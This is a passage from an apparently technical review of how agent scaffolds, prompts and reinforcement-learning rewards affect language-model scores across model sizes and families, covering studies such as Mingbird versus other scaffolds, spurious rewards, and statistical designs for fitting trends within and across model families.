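Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models at the other end of the capability range, all small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth was IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. They ran each model in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that end in a set of files, such as a cleaned data table or a short report. A program scored the files from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

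One of the scaffolds, Mingbird, was their own. It had the highest average score at every model size, with 0.664, 0.593, 0.762 and 0.968 from smallest to largest. The next best overall was pi, a minimal scaffold with four tools, which scored 0.172, 0.409, 0.714 and 0.893. The others were OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and goose, another coding product.

The test setup favored Mingbird in several ways. Its developers designed it for small models, and they also wrote the tasks and the scoring program. The tests ran on Windows in a folder with a space in its name, and the other scaffolds passed commands to a Unix-style shell that often rejected the path. Only Mingbird's prompt described the platform. The scores are also a poor measure of quality. Two reviewers judged the content of some finished work without knowing which scaffold had produced it, and both found it wrong in 8 of the 34 runs with a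 perfect score.

Each result comes from a single run per task, and scores with the smallest model varied especially widely. Mingbird's average with that model was 0.664 in the main experiment, 0.503 in a repeat and 0.431 in a third set of runs. Mingbird's lead over goose was steadier, at 0.508 and then 0.476.

### How the measure decides the trend

Wang and Huang tested whether the choice of scaffold matters more or less as models grow, and found that the answer depends on the measure. Their results below cover the 15 tasks with a usable score for every scaffold and model. The slope is the change for each tenfold increase in parameters, with its 95% interval.

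| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird's lead over the best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 | −0.591 (−0.836 to −0.251) |
| Mingbird's lead over goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 | −0.195 (−0.494 to +0.100) |
| Best minus worst, all five scaffolds | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 | +0.198 (−0.078 to +0.476) |
| Best minus worst, without mini-SWE-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 | +0.011 (−0.302 to +0.257) |

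Someone who published only the first row could report that scaffolds matter less as models grow, with an interval that excludes zero by a wide margin. The estimate in the third row suggests the opposite trend, but its interval includes zero.

The values in the first row fall mainly because pi improved so much. The best rival is goose at the smallest size and pi at the others, but this change makes little difference, since comparisons with pi alone imply a slope of about −0.57. The row shows how much someone already using pi would gain by switching. It does not show that any scaffold is good enough for a larger model, since Mingbird's lead over mini-SWE-agent was 0.819 with the 4.7-billion-parameter model, up from 0.652 with the smallest.

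Wang and Huang identify three ways an experiment like theirs can produce a trend that has little to do with how much scaffolding helps. The first is that one scaffold's score stays low across models. Mini-SWE-agent requires a correctly formatted Bash command in every reply, which the Qwen models rarely produced. Its format error ended 15 of 18 runs with each of the two smaller Qwen models and 16 of 18 with the largest, so its score only rose from 0.012 to 0.150. When the worst scaffold's score barely changes, the gap between best and worst grows as the best scaffold's score rises. Removing mini-SWE-agent cuts the slope from +0.198 to almost zero.

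Saturated tasks have the opposite effect. With the 4.7-billion-parameter model, Mingbird and goose both got a perfect score on 6 of the 15 tasks, and those ties pull the average lead down. Mingbird's lead is 0.262 across all 15 tasks but 0.436 on the other nine. The ceiling also affects the comparison with pi. Mingbird's lead is greatest with the largest Qwen model if we measure it as the share of the points pi lost that Mingbird recovers. Calculated from the average scores, that share is 59% with the smallest model, 31% with the middle one and 70% with the largest.

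The third distortion comes from the Granite model, which falls between two Qwen models in size but belongs to another family. OpenCode scored 0.000 with it, mostly because runs reached the time limit. As a result, the spread excluding mini-SWE-agent rises from 0.286 at the previous size to 0.791 with Granite, then falls to 0.318 at the next size. One scaffold failing with one unusual model thus produces what looks on a graph like a peak in the value of good scaffolding at around 4 billion parameters. Among the three Qwen models alone, the same measure has a slope of −0.255, with an interval from −0.579 to +0.031.

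Wang and Huang conclude that they cannot determine the direction from their four models. They recommend comparing scaffolds that all work at the smallest model size, on tasks that the largest model has not mastered, and using either a single model family or at least two families at every size.

### What the scaffold supplies

All three experiments offer some evidence about why a scaffold helps. The clearest comes from Wang and Huang, who switched off parts of Mingbird one at a time. They had built it around six checks that stop a model from declaring a task finished too early. Removing these checks lowered the two smaller models' scores by 0.080 and 0.117 and the larger two models' scores by almost nothing, and every interval included zero. Removing a single rule against repetition lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, that model produced files with the rule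 but none without it.

In the transcript of one task, the smallest model running in pi asked for a directory listing 274 times. Of these requests, 273 were identical and failed, and the error messages eventually filled the model's context. When the same model ran in Mingbird, the software blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the context, and the model finished the task.

Stronger models need different kinds of help. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one by one and ran their two strongest models on ProgramBench, where agents write a copy of an existing program. A set of file tools added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents designed for the benchmark, which study the original program and compare the copy's behaviour with it, added 5.9 and 4.5. Without help, agents tended to test the original program either far too much or hardly at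 all. In one task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the hidden tests, while the agent with all the components ran it 43 times and passed 68%.

Compressing the model's context to save tokens lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details the agent needed later. General-purpose helper agents also lowered the scores.

A scaffold can also supply computation that the model cannot do in a single call. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* for the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Checking whether a single link exists is a simple lookup. A scaffold can use the model to check one link at a time, keep a list of the points reached so far, and solve the problem in at most N² calls for a network of N points.

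To answer in one call, the model has to combine all those lookups internally. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that need a fixed number of steps if many operations run in parallel. This remains true if it writes a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Computer scientists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no amount of training can make such a model solve every route-finding problem.

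The theorem doesn't cover long chains of thought, so it doesn't show that today's reasoning systems need a scaffold. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, a model could match the scaffold if it was larger, wrote a longer chain of thought or was given an easier problem. On competition maths, a scaffold that called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per problem and merged the solutions reached 43.6%. The same model, trained on transcripts from the scaffold, reached about 36% in a single pass. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same training matched the scaffold's score.

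### Fitting the results together

A simple model of the gain accounts for most of these patterns. Suppose that a task has one part that the scaffold can supply, such as breaking out of a loop. Let b be the chance that the model would manage this part by itself, and a the chance that it can do everything else. The score is then a × b without the scaffold and a with it, so

gain = a × (1 − b)

A more capable model usually has a higher a, which raises the gain, and a higher b, which lowers it. Whether the gain grows or shrinks with capability depends on which changes faster. If the rest of the task is too hard for weak models, their low a limits the gain, so the gain grows with capability. If most models can do the rest, the gain shrinks as they become able to do the scaffold's part themselves.

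We can estimate both quantities from the published averages, because a is the score with the better scaffold and b is the simpler scaffold's score divided by a:

| Comparison | Model | a | b | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 19 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 22 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 28 |
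| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.92 | 6 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 2 |
| File-producing tasks, Mingbird over pi | Qwen3.5 0.75B | 0.66 | 0.26 | 49 |
| | Qwen3.5 1.9B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 18 |
| | Qwen3.5 4.7B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 8 |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1 |
| ProgramBench, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.52 | 0.86 | 7 |

Mingbird's lead over pi shrinks because b rises steeply. The smallest model gets stuck in loops, which rarely happens with the largest. Among the Claude models on GAIA, a rises while b hardly changes, so the gain grows. We would expect this if the missing part was a good search tool, since a better model cannot give itself one. Gemini and GPT-5.5 managed well with ReAct's browser, so they gained little. On the easier Level 1 questions, Opus did about as well in ReAct as in the other scaffolds.

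Across the five models on GAIA, the gain rises and then falls as the ReAct score increases, as it did for DeepSeek on SWE-bench Pro. The point where it falls does not match Kim and colleagues' rule, because Sonnet and Opus started above the rule's 45% threshold and still gained more than 20 points.

Task difficulty alone is not enough to predict the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only a third of the SWE-bench Pro sample, yet OpenCode barely improved its results. OpenCode did not supply what the model needed to fix the bugs it failed on. Better tools still helped on ProgramBench, where the agent has to decide how to investigate an unfamiliar program.

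This account can explain any pattern afterwards, because both quantities come from the scores it is supposed to explain. To make a prediction, researchers would have to measure b separately, for example by counting how often each model escapes from a loop without help, and then switch off the matching part of the scaffold on a series of models. Hu and colleagues tested their components on only two models, and Wang and Huang tested the repetition rule on only one. Wang and Huang did remove two other parts of Mingbird at all four model sizes, a reminder about the to-do list and the six completion checks. The reminder's effect had no consistent direction. The checks prevented three runs from ending with no files with the 1.9-billion-parameter model and none with the other three models, so the evidence for a rise and fall in this experiment consists of only three runs.

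## When controlled families and cross-family fits disagree

In Starace's GAIA results, among the three Claude models, those with higher ReAct scores gained more from the multi-role scaffold. A single line fitted through all five models shows the opposite trend, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had higher ReAct scores than the Claude models and gained much less.

### Two rising trends and a flat line

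A constructed example shows how this happens.

| Family | Capability of its three models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Newer | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 6, 10 |

Each unit of capability adds 5 points to the gain in the older family and 4 in the newer one. But a single line fitted to all six models has a slope of exactly zero and predicts a gain of 8 points for every model.

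The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families, which averages 4.5 points per unit of capability, and the slope between them. The older family has an average capability of 2 and an average gain of 10 points, while the newer family has an average capability of 5 and an average gain of 6, so the slope between families is −1.33. That slope gets 77% of the weight because most of the variation in capability is between the families, and the pooled slope comes out at about zero.

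The slope of 4.5 estimates how gains change when a developer makes a more capable model with the same recipe. The slope of zero describes how gains have changed across existing models, and it is a good forecast only if recipes keep changing as they have so far.

A single curve for all models could also fit the six points if it rose, dropped between 3 and 4, and rose again, because the families do not overlap in capability. Telling a family difference from a bend in a shared curve requires models from different families with similar capability.

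The benchmark data that Ruan and colleagues compiled include a real case of two families whose capabilities partly overlap, although it concerns scores and not gains. Between Pythia's 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag scores rise from 50% to 70% while TruthfulQA scores fall from 39% to 33%. Between Qwen1.5's 0.5-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag scores rise from 49% to 72% and TruthfulQA scores also rise, from 38% to 47%. If HellaSwag measures capability, the two families' TruthfulQA scores move in opposite directions over about the same range. But on MMLU the Pythia models are near chance and these Qwen models score 39% to 57%, so by that measure the families don't overlap, and a bend in a single shared trend could explain the difference.

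### A regression with family terms

To estimate the trend within families, researchers can fit this equation to every model's score with and without the technique:

Y = α_f + βc + τ_f T + δ(T × c) + e

- Y is a model's score in one condition, in points or log-odds.
- T is 1 with the technique and 0 without it.
- c is the model's capability.
- α_f is the family's intercept, which allows some families to score higher than others of equal capability without the technique.
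- β is the rise in the score without the technique per unit of capability.
- τ_f is the family's own technique effect, which allows some families to gain more than others of equal capability.
- δ is the interaction, or the change in the gain per unit of capability.
- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Subtracting the equation for T = 0 from the equation for T = 1 leaves

gain = τ_f + δc + noise

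so δ is the coefficient that shows whether the technique helps more as models improve. In the example, δ is 4.5 and τ_f is 1 for the older family and −16.5 for the newer one. At equal capability, the newer family would therefore gain 17.5 points less. If the researcher leaves out the family terms, δ becomes zero.

A family with only one tested model contributes nothing to the estimate of δ, because its τ_f can match that model's gain exactly for any value of δ. The equation also assumes one δ for all families. Giving each family its own δ would recover the slopes of 5 and 4, but estimates from two or three models per family are usually very noisy.

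Ruan and colleagues' method has no counterpart to τ_f, so it predicts the same gain for any two models with the same capability scores, even if they come from different families.

Forecasting a gain in a new family requires both δ and the family's τ_f, which is unknown. The researcher can estimate τ_f by testing one small member. If a model with capability 4 gains 12 points, the estimate for a model in the same family with capability 7 is 12 + 3 × 4.5 = 25.5 points.

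Models from one family are not independent observations. They share training data and methods, so if one gains more than the curve predicts, its relatives probably will too. For an average over equal-sized families of m models, this correlation multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between relatives' errors. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models come from 21 families, or about 3.7 per family. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information about an average gain as 33 independent models. Treating them as 77 would make the error bars too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole families, instead of single models, when estimating the uncertainty.

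Cai and colleagues prove a related result for their statistical model. With a fixed number of models per family, the standard errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of families, so halving them takes four times as many families. The proof assumes that families are independent, but Cai and colleagues count a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families. The errors of such a pair are probably correlated, so their 170 families are likely to provide less information than 170 independent families would.

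### Which models to leave out

A prediction test can look easy or hard depending on which models the researcher leaves out of the fit. These are the results of fitting the regression with family terms to the constructed example:

| Left out | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| One model at random (capability 2) | 10 | 10 |
| The strongest model (capability 6) | 11.2 | 10 |
| The whole newer family | 20, 25, 30 | 2, 6, 10 |

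With the newer family gone, the regression has no τ_f for it and has to borrow the older family's.

Leaving out random models is the easiest test for a fit to pass, because related models usually stay in the fit and show how the family responds. The test suits a researcher who wants to fill gaps in a table of results, but passing it is weak evidence that the fit will work for new models. Kim and colleagues' equation for agent teams predicted the best architecture in 87% of familiar configurations but for none of three newer models.

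Leaving out the strongest models tests whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, but the fit may already reflect family differences if it includes smaller models from the same families. In Ruan and colleagues' main test, this is true of 17 of the 30 held-out models, with 47 models in the fit. The other 13 come from six families with no member in the fit, although four of those 13 models are CodeLlama models, which Meta built from Llama-2.

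Cai and colleagues also kept smaller models from the same family when they withheld large ones, because their method needs these smaller models to estimate the family's level. But they removed closely related models of the same size. For example, to predict the instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B, they left out the base Llama-3 70B and everything derived from it, since including a near-copy in the fit would have revealed much of the answer.

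Leaving out whole families tests whether a result transfers to a developer whose models the researcher has never tried, while leaving out the newest models, which are not always the strongest, tests whether it survives changes in training. A test on new models may include few new families. In Ruan and colleagues' 2024 test, for example, Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5 were all successors to families in the original collection. Jamba, which combines attention layers with another type of layer, was a bigger departure.

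A forecast about next year's best models involves all of these difficulties except gap-filling. The closest test is to hold out every family released after a chosen date and report the errors in the predicted gain separately for the strongest models.

### Random rewards and Python prompts

The best-known warning about relying on one family comes from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several model families on maths problems. They replaced the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with less and less sensible rewards. This is retraining, not an elicitation method, but they interpret the results as training bringing out abilities the model already had.

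On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. The Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or got worse with the wrong-answer and random rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues trace the effect of these rewards to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. The rule favors whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the rule, scores rose or fell by chance. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised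 the share of answers with code above 90%.

They also tested a prompt that made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This involves no retraining, so it is a direct test of an elicitation method across families:

| Model | Gain in points | Score without the prompt | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
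| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the two Llama models started within a point of each other, but their gains differ by 46 to 53 points. No curve based only on the original score could predict these differences. The regression would include them in τ_f.

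Even models in the same family can change in opposite directions. The smaller general-purpose Qwen2.5 model gained 10 points, while the larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 19. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers and was right less often with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Checking whether code helps a model would therefore have predicted the direction of its change better than its family name did, but not the size. If Qwen2.5-7B had used code in every answer, at its usual accuracy with code, it would have lost only about 2 points.

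Some of Qwen's improvement came from a weak baseline. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the model did much better without its official chat format, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level.

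Wu and colleagues argue that spurious rewards work on Qwen mainly because it memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards that ignored the true answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

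Memorization may not fully explain why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model on two types of logic task, so the effect depends on how well a model suits the task as well as on its family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, and concluded that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are.

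Testing within one controlled family would not have exposed the problem. Within Qwen2.5-Math, random rewards worked faster on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the 1.5-billion one, which gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another competition set. A study of those two models could have reported that the technique improves with scale, which would have been true for that family. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on diverse families and including a spurious reward as a control. When the method being tested is a prompt, the equivalent control is an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

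### Both designs in one study

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used a controlled suite and a cross-family fit on the same tasks to test whether larger models are better at predicting what people say and do. The tasks came from the World Values Survey, Psych-101 (a collection of psychology experiments), and a study that has followed Americans since 1986.

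The controlled suite had 85 models that shared one architecture and one source of training text, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. For each amount of compute, the researchers used the best-performing balance of model size and training text. The cross-family set had 35 base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers placed these models on a scale using the first principal component of their benchmark scores. The table gives the share of variation in prediction error that each fit explained (r²).

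| Task | Controlled suite, by compute | Across families, by general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments | 0.97 | From 0 in one experiment to 0.63 in another |
| Long-term study of Americans | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| World Values Survey | 0.85 | From 0.06 (Pakistan) to 0.60 (Canada) |
| World Values Survey, Myanmar only | 0.9 | 0.08 |

In both designs, predictions generally improve in all three areas. The results differed sharply for Myanmar, where compute explained nearly all the variation in the controlled suite but general capability explained almost none across families. This is probably because every model in the suite learned from the same text, so a larger model could learn more from whatever that text contained about Myanmar. Different developers' data may contain very different amounts of text about Myanmar, with little relation to how well their models do on maths or science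 tests. In support of this, Ziems and colleagues found that the cross-family fit was better for places mentioned more often in a sample of web text (rank correlation 0.8).

They combined the designs by using the controlled suite to predict error from compute and the cross-family models to convert error into accuracy. For the long-term study, this implied that raising the best model's accuracy from 65% to 70% would take more than 1,000 times as much compute.

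Combining the two designs is least convincing where they disagree. For Myanmar, the researchers took the best cross-family model's error, 0.48 on a scale where zero is a perfect match, and applied the controlled suite's slope of −0.25. They concluded that the error would approach zero with 83 times the compute. But the cross-family results give little reason to expect that slope to hold for other developers' models. The researchers also treated the decline as a straight line, although their general equation relates the logarithm of error to the logarithm of compute. If the slope belongs to that equation, 83 times the compute would leave an error of about 0.16.

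A study of elicitation could copy the design that Ziems and colleagues used, although they measured scores rather than gains from a technique. A controlled suite would estimate δ, and the cross-family models would show how much τ_f varies. The suite would need much more compute, because the largest budget in the original was 10²⁰ operations and, according to the 2024 curves, chain-of-thought prompting begins to help on GSM8K at about 60 times that. Ziems and colleagues avoided this limit by measuring the probabilities that models assign to people's answers, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for a written chain of thought.

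### Choosing models on a budget

Testing a technique on dozens of models is expensive, especially for agents. To choose their smaller sets of models, Ruan and colleagues used V-optimality, a criterion from the theory of experimental design, which picks the subset whose fitted line would give the least uncertain predictions, on average, for the whole collection. In symbols, they choose the subset M that minimizes

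Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

with at most a set number of models in M. S is a table with one row per model in the collection and one column per capability score, and S_M contains only the rows for the chosen models. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting grid.

With a single capability score, measured as a deviation from its average, the formula reduces to the sum of squared scores over all the models divided by the same sum over the chosen ones. In the constructed example, choosing the models at 1 and 6 gives 17.5/12.5 = 1.4, while choosing those at 3 and 4 gives 17.5/0.5 = 35. The prediction variance is 25 times as large with the middle pair because their scores are close together, so a small error in either gain changes the line's slope a lot. With three scores, the criterion also favors models with different strengths, such as one that is good at coding but has modest general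 knowledge.

The calculation needs only existing benchmark scores, so researchers can choose models before running the technique on any of them. Ruan and colleagues included or excluded each of the 21 families as a whole, which left few enough combinations to check them all.

Twelve models chosen this way from the 47 nearly reproduced the full set's chain-of-thought curves, at least where there were models nearby. Random subsets did much worse, even with 16 models. This is unsurprising because 29 of the 47 belong to five older families (OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo/J, XGLM and BLOOM) that score near chance on MMLU, and a random dozen would include about seven of them on average. The plots of random subsets use a single random seed, so they do not show how much the results vary between random draws.

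V-optimality makes two assumptions that can cause problems when studying gains. It assumes that a straight line in log-odds is correct, so it favors extreme models and may leave too few in the middle to reveal a bend. It also treats models from the same family as independent. The recommended list of 12 models covers only four families (three sizes of Llama-2, two of Llama-3, three of DeepSeek-Coder and four of Falcon). That is enough to estimate a trend within families, but too few families to learn much about how much the technique's effect varies between them. Six families with two models each would take about as many runs and cover more recipes, but would give a less precise δ.

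The list is out of date. Its newest models are from Llama-3, released in April 2024, and it contains no models that developers trained to reason before answering. It also depends on eight benchmarks that can no longer separate the strongest models. Ruan and colleagues published their selection code, so the list can be updated by rerunning the code on current families and harder benchmarks. A study that includes the family terms should include at least two sizes from each family, as well as reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same base model where a developer has released both.
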